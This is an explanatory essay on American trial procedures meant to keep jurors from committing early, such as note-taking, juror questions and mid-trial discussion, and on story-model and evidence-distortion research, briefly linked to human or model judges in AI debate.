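# Trial procedures meant to keep jurors from deciding too early, and their use for judges of AI debate

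## Why courts try to keep jurors from deciding early, and the four procedures

Courts in the United States expect jurors, the lay people who decide the facts of a case, to reserve judgment until they have heard all the evidence, the lawyers' closing arguments and the judge's explanation of the law. Few people listen that way, and a juror may well form an early leaning, a tentative preference for one side, while witnesses are still to come. A leaning does little harm unless it becomes early commitment, which resists later evidence. The party that presents second must then win over people who have already chosen. From the 1990s onward, several state courts adopted procedures that bear on this problem. They let jurors take notes and submit written questions for witnesses, explained more of the law before the evidence began and, in a handful of places, let jurors discuss the evidence with one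 another during the trial.

Judges of AI debates may face the same problem. In AI debate, a method of overseeing AI systems, two systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge, either a person or another model, picks one. The idea is that someone who could not find the answer unaided may still recognise which case holds up once an opponent has attacked it. That depends on the judge giving the later speeches a fair hearing instead of settling on an answer after the opening speech.

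### The order of a trial

The Arizona Supreme Court's *Order Amending the Arizona Rules of Civil Procedure and Related Provisions* (2016) sets out a sequence that most American trials follow closely. After the jurors take their oath, the trial judge gives them preliminary instructions. The plaintiff (in a criminal trial, the prosecution) then makes an opening statement, and the defendant may make one right away or wait until the plaintiff has presented all its evidence. The plaintiff calls witnesses, whom the defence may cross-examine. The defence then calls its own witnesses, and the plaintiff may answer with rebuttal evidence. The party with the burden of proof speaks first and last in the closing arguments. The trial judge gives the final instructions, which state the law the jurors must apply, either before or after those arguments. Indiana Courts' *Indiana Jury Rules* (2011) also allow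 either. In most American courts, jurors may not discuss the evidence even among themselves until they retire to deliberate, as a Colorado trial judge explains in *Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado*, and the trial judge typically repeats this ban several times.

Because of this order, jurors in a two-week trial may spend most of the first week hearing the plaintiff's witnesses. A theory known as the story model holds that jurors arrange evidence into a causal story and choose the verdict that fits it best. If that is right, they start building the story mostly from one side's evidence. Jurors also learn the law late, which adds to the problem. In a suit over a road accident, for example, the injuries may be terrible while the dispute is about whether the driver took reasonable care. A juror who hears days of medical testimony before anyone explains that question may already have answered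 a different one, such as whether the plaintiff deserves help.

Early commitment does not always help the plaintiff, who presents first. Lawyers often fear a primacy effect, in which jurors give extra weight to what they hear first. But Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues, in *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials* (2003), point out that the defence usually makes an opening statement too, and that cross-examination can expose weak points in the plaintiff's case early on. Jurors who find the plaintiff unconvincing could start to lean towards the defence. A recency effect, in which the last thing heard weighs most, is also possible. Diamond and colleagues cite a 1959 experiment by the psychologists Norman Miller and Donald Campbell, who used the summary of a civil trial and varied the timing. The second side was more persuasive when a long interval separated the two sides and people decided straight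 after the second; with different timing, the first side had the advantage. Which party early commitment hurts may depend on the length of the trial and the strength of the opening witnesses.

### From the silent juror to the active one

The ban on early discussion is old, but the jury is older. The earliest English jurors consulted one another freely and investigated matters themselves. By the eighteenth century, the jurist William Blackstone was describing jurors who heard all the evidence in open court and then withdrew to deliberate. American courts adopted the English rules and kept the ban so that jurors would stay open-minded until they had heard all the evidence.

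The arrangement makes sense if jurors store testimony without judging it. In *Recent Evaluative Research on Jury Trial Innovations*, Dann and Hans (2004) reject this assumption that jurors are "blank slates" who wait for deliberation before forming opinions, because research had found that jurors evaluate evidence and develop opinions as the trial goes along. Michael Brown, a trial judge in Tucson, likened the traditional juror to "a potted plant" in an interview with Eigo (2001), in *O, Pioneer*. Brown had also written a short film, *Order in the Classroom*, about a college course run on courtroom rules. The students may not take notes, ask questions or talk to one another, nobody tells them what the course is about, and by Brown's account they all fail.

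If jurors interpret testimony as they hear it, banning discussion before deliberation looks like less of a safeguard. Diamond and colleagues describe how a juror can misunderstand a piece of testimony, form an impression from it, and interpret later testimony in light of that impression. Nobody can correct the mistake because nobody knows about it. By the time the juror mentions it in deliberation, the impression may be hard to change, and the other jurors may not remember the testimony well enough to correct it. On this view, the ban keeps jurors from voicing early leanings but not from forming them. Opponents of reform could accept the same psychology but argue that people who process information actively may also recall it selectively. The two sides disagree about whether giving jurors more to do helps them catch their own errors or makes them hold more firmly to their early views.

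### How the four procedures work

Note-taking is the simplest of the changes. Under Arizona's present civil rules, the trial judge should tell jurors that they may take notes and should supply the materials. Jurors may consult their notes during recesses and deliberations, and court staff destroy them afterwards. The State Bar of Arizona's *Preliminary Instructions* (2020), model texts for trial judges to read aloud, caution jurors not to let writing distract them from the testimony and to trust their own memory over another juror's notes. Notes could weaken an early leaning by preserving details that do not fit it, so that a juror can check in the last week what a witness said in the first. They could also strengthen an early leaning, because nobody writes down everything, and a juror who already favours the plaintiff may record mostly what helps the plaintiff and later treat the notes as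 a neutral record.

The trial judge screens jurors' written questions before a witness hears them. In Arizona, a juror gives an unsigned question to court staff. The trial judge discusses it with the lawyers, who may object out of the jury's hearing, and asks the witness the question if the rules of evidence allow it. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Rule Change 2014(14)* (2014) provides for a similar review and lets the trial judge reword a question for good cause. According to a 2004 Vermont decision quoted by Dann and Hans, the vast majority of states and all ten federal circuits that had considered the matter let trial judges decide whether to allow juror questions in criminal cases. Many trial judges still did not allow them.

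Asking a question can help a juror fill a gap in the testimony before building on a guess. But jurors can just as easily use questions to support a theory they already hold. Someone convinced that the driver was drunk will ask about the bar rather than the brakes. Diamond and colleagues note that some gaps in testimony exist because the rules of evidence keep the answer out, and that a juror who asks and gets no reply may start to speculate. Arizona's model text therefore warns jurors not to guess why the trial judge left a question unasked or what the witness would have replied.

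Preliminary instructions tell jurors part of the law before they hear the evidence. These instructions have always covered conduct, but the Arizona reformers also wanted them to cover the specific case, with the elements of each claim, the expected defences, definitions of technical terms and, in complex cases, a glossary. A juror who knows from the start that the plaintiff must prove both carelessness and causation can sort testimony under those headings and notice when a vivid witness has addressed only one of them. The same list might also encourage jurors to decide early, because the plaintiff presents evidence on each element first. The State Bar of Arizona acknowledges that the parties cannot settle some legal disputes until the evidence is in, so the more detail a trial judge gives at the outset, the greater the chance that the final instructions will differ.

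Mid-trial discussion, in which jurors talk about the evidence before formal deliberation begins, bears most directly on early commitment, and its effects are sharply disputed. Supporters expect other jurors to correct someone who voices a hasty view, or at least to point out that the defence has yet to be heard. Jurors may also become more cautious when they learn that others saw the same witness differently. Critics expect discussion to strengthen early views. Diamond and colleagues cite work in social psychology in which people who had stated a position publicly were sometimes harder to move afterwards. A forceful juror might also win the others over before the defence has called any witnesses. The psychologist Robert MacCoun warned that a whole jury might come to share the same bias early, which would take away some of the benefit of deliberating later. All of these effects could occur,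 in different juries or in the same one. Jurors under the traditional ban on discussion also form early judgments, so settling the dispute requires comparing their leanings with those of jurors who are allowed to talk.

### Arizona's 1995 reforms

Arizona was the first state to put mid-trial discussion into its rules. The change began with a 1993 article in which B. Michael Dann, then a trial judge in Phoenix, argued that courts had turned jurors from participants into onlookers. Stanley Feldman, a justice of the state supreme court, read it and asked Dann to lead a committee on juries. The committee included judges, trial lawyers and several former jurors, and Dann gave the former jurors much of the credit for the result. In 1994 the committee published *Jurors: The Power of 12*, which made 55 recommendations on subjects ranging from jurors' pay to treating their stress after a verdict.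 Of these, 28 concerned the conduct of the trial.

The Arizona Supreme Court changed its rules to adopt 13 of the recommendations, including fuller preliminary instructions, written juror questions and mid-trial discussion. Under another rule, jurors were told they could take notes. Eigo reports that, by the American Judicature Society's count, the state had at least partly carried out 41 of the 55 recommendations by 1999.

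Most of this was meant to help jurors understand the trial. Hannaford-Agor, Hans and Munsterman (2002), in *Speaking Rights*, quote the Arizona court's wish for trials that were "more educational and less adversarial" and for a more democratic experience for jurors. Even mid-trial discussion had several aims besides preventing early stories. The committee argued that jurors would understand more if they could talk, and that they could raise questions and impressions while these were fresh. It also hoped to reduce private conversations and cliques, having heard of a trial in which jurors who shared a car to court had formed opinions without the rest. Its one argument about early leanings was that discussion might reveal a juror's provisional opinions, so that the others could check them against what they knew. The committee assumed that jurors would form such opinions and wanted them discussed,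 a more modest aim than preventing them.

The resulting provision, Rule 39(f) of the Arizona Rules of Civil Procedure, let jurors discuss the evidence among themselves during recesses. All of them had to be in the jury room, and they had to "reserve judgment about the outcome of the case until deliberations commence". The trial judge could limit or forbid discussion for good cause. If one juror went out for a cigarette, the others had to stop discussing the case. Trial judges did not tell jurors whether using the bathroom next to the jury room counted as an absence.

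The committee had also wanted to allow discussion in criminal trials, but the court declined. The proposal was raised again, and in November 2000 the governors of the State Bar voted against a majority report supporting it. Defence lawyers had argued that jurors' first impression of an accused person is likely to be unfavourable, and that jurors would be talking about the case before the judge had instructed them on reasonable doubt. Until deliberation begins, *Rule 19.3* of the Arizona Rules of Criminal Procedure (2017) still requires trial judges to forbid jurors to have any conversation about the case or to "form or express any opinion". Under *Rule 18.6*, criminal jurors in Arizona do receive preliminary instructions and may submit written questions.

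### Where jurors may talk today

The Arizona Supreme Court moved Rule 39(f) to Rule 40(h)(1)(B) when it reissued its civil rules, effective January 2017. All three conditions remain almost word for word, but the trial judge now "should" rather than "shall" give the instruction. Rule 40 is not among the Arizona amendments listed as taking effect in January 2024 in *Civil Rules Update* (2025), a survey by the law firm JSH.

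The instructions jurors hear have changed a little more. In the 1990s Arizona's trial judges typically told jurors not to discuss who should win. The State Bar's 2020 text warns them against forming "final opinions" about any fact or the outcome, but does not expressly forbid them to voice tentative ones. Colorado's supreme court authorised a pilot programme in the late 1990s and added mid-trial discussion to the civil rules through the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Rule Change 2010(10)* (2010). Jurors there, by contrast, must avoid "discussing any potential outcome" as well as reaching a conclusion, and a trial judge can prohibit discussion only by finding good cause in the particular case. The permission covers civil trials in the state's district courts but not in its county courts (Villaseñor and Quinto, 2023, *Pre-Deliberation Discussion Makes Sense*).

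Indiana goes furthest, combining all four procedures in Rule 20 of Indiana Courts' *Indiana Jury Rules* (2010). Before opening statements, the trial judge must explain the issues and the burdens of proof, and must tell jurors that they may take notes, submit written questions and discuss the evidence in the jury room when all are present. The rule also covers alternate jurors, who may never vote on the verdict, and applies in both civil and criminal trials. Its status in criminal trials is not entirely settled. In a separate statement attached to an order of the Indiana Supreme Court, one justice asked the court for guidance on a conflict between the discussion rule and the state statute on the warnings judges must give criminal juries.

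*Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado* adds two more jurisdictions from older surveys. A 2009 survey lists North Dakota as a state that allows mid-trial discussion. In the District of Columbia, according to a 2002 article, no rule provides for it, but trial judges may permit it at their discretion.

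## When jurors start to lean: experiments and jurors' own reports

Any procedure meant to stop jurors from deciding too early rests on some view of how they decide. The most influential is the story model, which the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed in the 1980s. It holds that jurors turn evidence into stories, and experiments with mock jurors, people who decide a simulated trial for research, support this well. Other psychologists took up the separate question of whether an early story distorts how jurors interpret later evidence. It is harder still to know how often this happens in real trials, because studies of real trials have relied mostly on what jurors remember afterwards.

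### From testimony to verdict

Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, describe trial evidence as a large body of material that jurors receive out of order and with many gaps. Witnesses rarely testify in the order in which things happened, and the meaning of one statement may depend on another that a different witness makes days later. On this account, jurors cope by working from their own summary instead of the raw testimony.

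The juror summarizes the evidence as a story, putting the events that seem credible in order of time and joining them with causes and motives. In the story, something sets the episode off, a person forms a goal and acts on it, and consequences follow. The juror fills gaps in the testimony from general knowledge of how such events usually go. The juror must also learn what the possible verdicts are, and in a criminal trial most of that information comes at the end, in the judge's instructions. The juror then looks for the verdict that best fits the story. For example, a juror who believes that the defendant was "pinned against a wall" must decide whether that counts as "unable to escape" under the law of self-defence. If some element of the crime is not proved beyond a reasonable doubt, the juror will probably default to not guilty.

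A juror may construct several stories, and *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996) describes what leads the juror to accept one of them. One factor is coverage, the share of the evidence that the story accounts for. Another is coherence, which combines consistency (no contradictions), plausibility (a fit with what the juror knows of the world) and completeness (no missing parts). Uniqueness affects confidence, because a juror who finds two stories coherent will trust each of them less.

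Hastie and Pennington use the murder trial of the former football star O. J. Simpson as their example. The prosecution told one continuous story, in which Simpson left his houseguest at 9:36 p.m., stabbed his former wife and her companion at about 10:15 and was back at his house by 10:54, leaving blood and gloves behind. In one of the defence's stories, the police settled on Simpson within hours, and a racist detective then planted blood to make sure he was convicted. This story explained the same bloodstains, so a juror who found it coherent could no longer treat the prosecution's story as the only one available. How plausible it seemed depended on what a juror knew of the police, and Hastie and Pennington think this explains much of the difference between Black and white Americans' reactions to the acquittal. They admit that their analysis, which they made after the verdict, is speculative.

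The model does not imply that jurors settle on a story early. A juror can still be considering two stories at the end of the trial, and can replace a story with a better one. The model predicts early commitment only if we also assume that the first story is hard to replace.

The model does suggest one way late instruction does harm. Jurors in Hastie and Pennington's research struggled with an instruction that a person claiming self-defence must "exhaust all means to avoid combat". Many interpreted it through the story they already had. They imagined what the defendant could have done before the fight and concluded, misreading the law, that he had lost his right to the defence because he should never have been there. By contrast, four trial judges who worked through two of the same cases knew the elements of the likely verdicts from the start and looked for evidence on each as they built their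 stories. With only four judges, this is a pilot study at best, but the difference is what one would expect if knowing the law early changes how people listen.

### Testing the story model

The earliest test appeared in Pennington and Hastie's *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986). Mock jurors heard the evidence and the judge's instructions, then described how they understood the case. Hastie's *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (1999) reports that their summaries were structured as narratives rather than lists of arguments for and against. Jurors who reached different verdicts had constructed different stories.

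A 1988 experiment by Pennington and Hastie, described in OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011), used a surprise memory test because asking people to explain themselves might itself prompt them to talk in stories. Pennington and Hastie took a real trial in which a man called Johnson had killed a man called Caldwell, and reduced the evidence to 119 short statements. Some belonged to the prosecution's story of murder, some to the defence's story of self-defence, some to both and some to neither. After giving a verdict, participants had to say which statements they had read. Those who convicted recognised more of the prosecution's statements. They also more often thought they had read statements that were not shown to them but followed from the prosecution's story. Those who acquitted made the same kind of error in favour of the defence.

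Because the memory test came after the verdict, it can't show whether the story produced the verdict or the verdict changed what people remembered. Pennington and Hastie's next experiment tested the cause more directly by varying the order of the statements. In story order, a side's evidence followed the sequence of the original events. In witness order, it was grouped by witness, roughly as it had been at the real trial. When the prosecution's evidence was in story order and the defence's in witness order, 78% of participants convicted, compared with 31% when the two sides' orders were swapped. The evidence was the same, so the order alone changed the conviction rate by 47 percentage points. People were also most confident when they had heard the evidence in story order.

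This strongly supports the story model, but it doesn't show that speaking first helps. Both sides presented all their evidence, and the side that was easier to follow had the advantage whether or not it spoke first. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, make the same distinction about Pennington and Hastie's 1992 experiments, which compared story order with an arrangement by legal issue. Participants remembered the evidence equally well under both arrangements, so better recall cannot explain why their verdicts differed. In the 1992 work, people who judged the case once, at the end, behaved as the story model predicts, but people who gave a rating after every block of evidence seemed to adjust a running score.

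Hastie reports two unpublished results that bear more directly on early stories. In one, 75% of mock jurors convicted when an opening statement had previewed the prosecution's story, compared with 40% when it had previewed the defence's. The gap is large and statistically reliable, but without a group that heard no preview, it is unclear which side's opening caused it. In the other, where the defence had only a weak story to offer, conviction rates were 48 to 54% when it told that story and 42 to 45% when it told none. That difference could be chance, but it hints that a poor alternative may do nothing to weaken jurors' belief in the first story.

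Most of this research used criminal cases. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) extended it to civil suits. Twenty students thought aloud while they decided whether a company owed punitive damages, which punish a defendant and are separate from any compensation. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological narrative, three relied mainly on the legal elements, and two did neither. Only one of the twenty considered every element in the judge's instructions. Hastie and Pennington also concede that they had not studied racially or politically charged crimes, where an early leaning might be strongest, and that a few mock jurors skipped parts of the process.

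### Reading new evidence through a leaning

Kurt Carlson and J. Edward Russo, then at Cornell's business school, tried to explain how an early story leads to early commitment. They suspected predecisional distortion, in which a person reads new evidence as more favourable to the side they currently prefer than it is. Researchers had already found this in shoppers choosing between products.

The American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) describes the procedure. Participants watched a twenty-minute video that Wisconsin shows to prospective jurors, which tells them not to reach "hasty opinions or conclusions". They then read a packet with a case's background, the opening arguments and witness affidavits. As they read, they marked which party each piece of evidence favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards and how confident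 they were that this verdict would win in the end. They gave their final verdict without looking back at the packet.

A juror who rates an affidavit as favouring the plaintiff has not necessarily distorted it, because the affidavit may really help the plaintiff. Measuring distortion therefore requires a baseline, which Marshall (2015), in *Predecisional Information Distortion of Trial Evidence*, took from a control group's ratings of the same items. If the control group rates an affidavit 5 on a nine-point scale, which is neutral, a juror who leans towards the plaintiff and rates it 6 has distorted it by one point towards the side they favour, as has a juror who leans towards the defendant and rates it 4.

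Carlson and Russo gave a civil case to 126 students and a criminal case to another 122, then repeated the experiment with 148 prospective jurors at a courthouse in Kenosha County, Wisconsin. Some distortion towards the leading verdict appeared in 75% of the students and 85% of the prospective jurors. Random error alone would produce apparent distortion of this kind in about half of people, so the size of the distortion is more informative than these shares. It was about twice as large in the prospective jurors as in the students, and it grew with a person's confidence in the leading verdict. Carlson and Russo thought that the prospective jurors, who were older, had come with firmer beliefs, became confident sooner and therefore distorted more. Whatever the reason, experiments on students may understate the problem in court.

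All these people had seen a video warning them against hasty conclusions, but a juror can obey such a warning and still lean toward one side. Carlson and Russo discussed a possible remedy, an extra instruction before the trial telling jurors to avoid even a slight leaning until they have heard all the evidence and arguments. This is much stricter than Arizona's model text, which cautions jurors against "final opinions". It is unclear whether people could follow the stricter advice. Carlson and Russo cited unpublished evidence that awareness of the bias greatly reduces it, but the experiments did not include a warning against leaning.

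Distorted ratings may not change the verdict either. Marshall varied whether the first piece of evidence strongly favoured guilt or innocence. Participants interpreted later items as leaning toward the side the first one favoured, and knowing which side had supplied the evidence made no difference. But the first item had no detectable effect on their verdicts. Roughly 74% acquitted, and Marshall suspects that a general reluctance to convict hid the effect.

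### An illustration in numbers

Small distortions can matter because they accumulate. In an invented example, a case has six items of evidence, three for the plaintiff and three for the defence. Each plaintiff's item is worth +1 and each defence item −1 in log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. Zero means a 50% chance that the plaintiff is right, and +1 means about 73%. The six items cancel out, so a juror who reads them all correctly ends at 50%.

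Now let the juror shift every new item towards the current leader by 0.2 times the current lead:

new total = old total + value of the item + 0.2 × old total

| After item | Three plaintiff's items, then three defence items | Alternating, plaintiff first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 | +2.20 | +0.20 |
| 3 | +3.64 | +1.24 |
| 4 | +3.37 | +0.49 |
| 5 | +3.04 | +1.59 |
| 6 | +2.65 | +0.90 |

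When the plaintiff presents all its evidence first, the juror finishes at +2.65, or 93% for the plaintiff. The juror's growing lean inflates the plaintiff's second and third items, which count for 1.20 and 1.44 instead of 1. The juror is therefore at +3.64 when the defence begins, and that lead shrinks the first defence item from −1 to −0.27. To bring the juror back to 50%, each defence item would have to be 1.73 times as strong as each of the plaintiff's. Alternating the items reduces the distortion by keeping the lead small, but the plaintiff still opens every exchange, and the juror ends at +0.90, or 71%.

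The rule agrees with Carlson and Russo's finding that distortion grows with confidence, but the figure of 0.2 is not an estimate from juror data. The example also assumes that the juror has a perfect memory, which is important for what follows.

### When the last word wins

A juror who followed that rule would always favour whoever went first. People often favour whoever went second instead, as Miller and Campbell found when a long gap separated the two sides. The natural explanation is forgetting, since after a gap the first case has faded from memory while the second is fresh. When the two sides follow each other directly and the decision comes much later, both have faded about equally and the advantage of going first can appear, as it did in the same experiment.

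If the juror in the illustration also forgets a quarter of the existing lead before each new item, with the distortion unchanged, the same three plaintiff's items followed by three defence items end at −0.73, or 32% for the plaintiff. The juror now favours the side that spoke last, despite distorting every item towards the leader. A recency effect in the verdict therefore does not prove that jurors kept an open mind.

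Experiments with legal cases have not settled whether primacy or recency is more common. In *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, D. C. Pennington (1982) complained that earlier researchers had ignored how a courtroom works. Pennington kept the structure of a criminal trial and found primacy. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) lists results on both sides, including a 1969 experiment with clear primacy and a 1972 one with recency in three of its four conditions. It also reports two new experiments, with 221 and 332 participants, about an employee accused of stealing from the company safe, in which going last consistently helped a side.

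They also asked some participants, halfway through the evidence, which verdict they were leaning towards. If stating a leaning hardened it, these people should have stuck more closely to the evidence they saw first, but they did not. This partly answers the worry that Carlson and Russo's method, which repeatedly asks people which side is ahead, might create the leanings it measures. It is also modest evidence against the fear that voicing an early view makes a juror less likely to change it. But choosing an option on a screen, with a reminder that the choice is not binding, commits a person far less than announcing a view to other jurors. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* (2022), a commentary for trial lawyers, describes the published version of this work as surprising, since lawyers expect the opening statement to supply the story and the story to decide the verdict.

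How often people have to give a judgment may account for some of the disagreement. Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 participants four prosecution items and four defence items in a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother tried for killing her children. Participants who rated the probability of guilt after every item ended at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. The order made no reliable difference among those who gave a rating only after each full set. It also made no reliable difference in a second experiment, where 93 people judged the first set item by item and the second as a whole. So recency seems to come from updating on each of the latest items in turn, which may matter for a judge of an AI debate who records a probability after every speech.

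Qiao and Lagnado also report that the item-by-item ratings matched the results of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. But they took the strength of each item from the participants' own answers, so someone who overrated an item because it suited the leading side would easily pass this check.

### When real jurors say they leaned

Jurors in laboratory experiments read for an hour or less, and their verdicts don't affect a real defendant. The best evidence about actual trials comes from two large sets of questionnaires that jurors filled in afterward.

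The civil data come from an evaluation of Arizona's discussion rule, which compared juries that were allowed to discuss the case during the trial with juries that were not. In *The Timing of Opinion Formation by Jurors in Civil Cases*, Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues (2000) used answers from 1,385 jurors in 172 trials to compare three models of juror decision making by what each implies about when jurors form opinions. Jurors reported when they began to lean, whether and when they changed their minds, and when they finally decided.

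Very few of the Arizona jurors reported even starting to lean by the end of the opening statements, although two jury consultants quoted in *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) held that "the vast majority of jurors" are disposed towards a verdict by then. Trial judges ask jurors to keep an open mind until the end, but most began to lean earlier. Waters and Hans report that 24% began to lean during the plaintiff's evidence, 19% during the defence's, and about one in five only in deliberation. Jurors tended to decide later than they leaned, and 46% said they made up their minds during deliberation, far more than named any other stage. This pattern is consistent with the story model, under which jurors can form a provisional story from the evidence and keep it open to revision.

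Some jurors held off longer than others, both in complex cases and in weak ones. Better-educated jurors began to lean earlier than the rest but changed their minds more often and decided later, so leaning early is evidently not the same as deciding early.

Waters and Hans asked criminal jurors similar questions. Their data cover 3,497 jurors in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C., and 92% of the jurors approached replied.

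| | Civil jurors (Arizona) | Criminal jurors (four cities) |
|---|---|---|
| Began to lean during the plaintiff's or prosecution's evidence | 24% | over 37% |
| Began to lean during the defence's evidence | 19% | 15% |
| Began to lean during deliberation | about 20% | 20% |

Only 9% of the criminal jurors traced their leaning to the opening statements. The prosecution's evidence did more to start a leaning than the plaintiff's evidence did in civil trials, which fits the worry that the side presenting first shapes jurors' initial view of the case. But 62% of the criminal jurors changed their minds at least once. Of all the criminal jurors, 18% did so during the prosecution's evidence and 24% during deliberation.

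Such shifts by individual jurors rarely overturned a clear majority. When at least eight of twelve jurors favoured conviction on the first vote, the jury convicted 89% of the time, and majorities of that size for acquittal prevailed at almost the same rate. This may mean that jurors carried early commitments into the jury room, but it could equally mean that strong evidence had persuaded most of them before they got there. Earlier work on the same data found that first votes closely followed the strength of the evidence.

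Jurors can also vote against a leaning they still hold. Waters and Hans asked jurors what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". On 38% of the juries, at least one juror would have decided against the group. Of these 351 jurors, about a tenth of the sample, 269 had gone along with the majority and 82 had held out until the jury hung. Over 40% of those who went along said they had changed their minds during deliberation, compared with about a quarter of the other jurors. Some of them may have changed their votes without fully changing their minds.

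### Why recollection is not enough

Jurors gave these answers after they knew how the trial had come out, which may have affected what they remembered. If people who have just convicted "remember" testimony that nobody gave, because it suits their verdict, as in the 1988 memory test, they may also misremember how their own opinions changed. A juror who leaned towards the defendant for an afternoon and then convicted could easily forget that earlier leaning. The judge had also repeatedly told jurors to reserve judgment, and even an honest juror may prefer to recall having done so. Both errors would make leanings look later or rarer than they were.

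The stages of a trial also differ in length. Opening statements may take an hour and the prosecution's evidence a week, so even if jurors were equally likely to start leaning at any moment, far more of them would name the evidence as the stage when they did. The small share who named the openings therefore does not show that openings have little influence. An opening statement could also shape how a juror hears the first witness without producing any leaning that the juror notices.

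Waters and Hans can say when jurors in criminal trials began to lean and when they wavered, but not when they decided, because the jurors were not asked. The project's advisory committee had strongly advised against the question because it feared that the answers might give losing parties grounds to attack verdicts.

Most importantly, jurors cannot report distortion, because someone who reads an ambiguous affidavit as favouring the plaintiff simply believes that it does. Carlson and Russo detected distortion by comparing ratings with a baseline. On a questionnaire, two jurors might both write that they began to lean during the plaintiff's evidence and never changed their minds, even if one weighed the defence fairly and found it weak while the other hardly listened.

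## Mock-jury experiments on note-taking

Psychologists have run many mock-jury experiments on note-taking, and nearly all found that people who take notes remember more. Jurors can't weigh evidence they have forgotten, but better memory doesn't necessarily keep them from deciding too early. A juror may remember every defence witness and still have dismissed each of them because of a story formed in the first hour. The experiments mostly measured memory and sometimes the quality of verdicts. None of those described below tracked how jurors' leanings changed during the trial.

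### Two ways notes can help

Taking notes may help jurors even if they never reread them. To write a note, a juror has to pick out a point, summarize it and often connect it with something said earlier, and this effort helps the juror remember the material. Psychologists call this the encoding effect. Notes also give the juror a record to consult later, which is called the external storage effect. Lorek, Centifanti and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Prior Trial Experience on Mock Jurors’ Note Taking*, trace the distinction to educational research of the early 1970s.

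Writing notes and having them to consult affect a juror's early story differently. Connecting new testimony with earlier testimony while writing helps memory, but jurors also build stories this way, so a juror who thinks hard while writing may end up with a firmer version of the first story. The written record can correct a story if it contains something the story leaves out. To separate the two effects, experimenters take away some participants' notes before testing their memory. If those participants still do better than people who took no notes, the writing itself must have helped.

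### What notes do for memory

Rosenhan, Eisner and Robinson (1994), in *Notetaking Can Aid Juror Recall*, showed 144 students a 75-minute video based on a complicated fraud case. Half of them took notes and kept them for a test of mostly open questions. The note-takers remembered more and were more involved in the proceedings. Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004), in *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, report that the most common score was 39 among note-takers and 10 among the rest, though Rosenhan and colleagues called the evidence for better recall significant "but not robust". Students with fuller, more accurate and better organised notes also scored higher, perhaps because attentive people both write good notes and remember well. According to *Methods of conveying information to jurors*, a Scottish Government review of this research, the video contained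 only opening speeches. The students therefore never had to weigh a first impression against later testimony.

*Effects of Notetaking on Verdicts and Evidence Processing in a Civil Trial* (ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois, 1994) examined verdicts as well as memory. The experimenters played 192 people eligible for jury service a two-hour audiotape of a toxic tort case, in which four plaintiffs sued a chemical company over harm from a dangerous substance. The plaintiffs had injuries of different severity and deserved different awards. The experimenters randomly assigned people to take no notes, to take notes and keep them, or to take notes and give them up before deciding. Note-takers recalled more of the relevant evidence. They also distinguished more correctly among the plaintiffs when assigning liability and setting compensation.

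Whether jurors distinguished among the plaintiffs is better evidence about early commitment than their recall scores are, because someone who settled early on a story about a careless company poisoning its neighbours might well compensate everyone alike. *Misinformation encountered during a simulated jury deliberation can distort jurors' memory* (Thorley, Beaton and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar mock trial, run by Fitzgerald in 2000, in which some jurors wrongly recalled that all four plaintiffs had developed cancer when only one had. So ForsterLee's note-takers may have told the plaintiffs apart simply because they remembered who had which illness, and not because they held off deciding.

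Accounts of the 1994 experiment differ on whether note-takers had to keep their notes to benefit from them. ForsterLee and colleagues found that note-takers performed almost identically with and without access to their notes, and so attributed the benefit to encoding. The Scottish Government review reports that only those who kept their notes recalled significantly more than people without notes. Both can be true if the two groups of note-takers had similar scores but only one group's gain was statistically significant. In that case, the evidence for encoding is weaker than it first appears.

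Horowitz and Bordens ran a larger experiment in 2002 with 576 people from the community. They watched a civil trial of about an hour and deliberated in juries of six or twelve. After the verdict, the experimenters collected the notes and tested each person's memory. Note-takers recalled more, and their advantage was greater in the juries of twelve, where one person's notes may have filled gaps in another's. Because jurors had their notes while deliberating, the experiment can't separate the effect of writing notes from the effect of consulting them.

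### Notes against transcripts and notebooks

Horowitz and ForsterLee (2001) tested whether notes help only by storing testimony, in which case a complete transcript should help more. According to the Scottish Government review, they showed 195 people from the community a one-hour video of a civil trial, again with four plaintiffs whose claims differed in law. Groups of five or six then deliberated for up to thirty minutes. Some participants had taken notes, while others received a transcript of the evidence to use in deliberation and in the memory test. The transcript improved recall, but no more than notes did. Notes also helped juries reach the legally correct result for each plaintiff, while the transcript did not.

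This is a stricter test of verdict quality than most mock trials allow, because there was a right answer under the law. Writing may have made people think about how the plaintiffs differed, or it may be hard to find anything in a long transcript in half an hour. An experiment by Kelly in 2010 supports the second explanation. Kelly showed 92 psychology students a 55-minute video of a criminal trial. Some received a transcript, some a package with a chronology, a flowchart and written directions on the law, and some both. The students with the package remembered the facts better than those with only a transcript, even though they had written none of it themselves.

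In 2014, Hope, Eales and Mirashi designed a trial-ordered notebook to make jurors' own notes easier to use. It had headings for each stage of the trial and each witness, and separate spaces for what the prosecution and the defence brought out. In their test with 58 people, those who used the notebook recalled more than those who wrote on blank paper, who did only slightly better than people without notes.

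Thorley, Baxter and Lorek, in *The Impact of Note Taking Style and Note Availability at Retrieval* (2016), compared the two kinds of notes and also took some participants' notes away before testing their recall. The 130 participants, nearly all students, were divided into five groups of 26 and watched thirty minutes of footage from a real murder trial in New Jersey. The prosecution argued that Daniel Bias had shot his wife. The defence argued that she was threatening suicide and that the gun went off as he tried to take it from her. The researchers divided the trial into 210 pieces of information and counted how many each person noted and later recalled. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more each group recalled than people who took no notes.

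| | Notes taken away before the test | Notes kept for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Blank paper | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Trial-ordered notebook | 1.10 | 2.42 |

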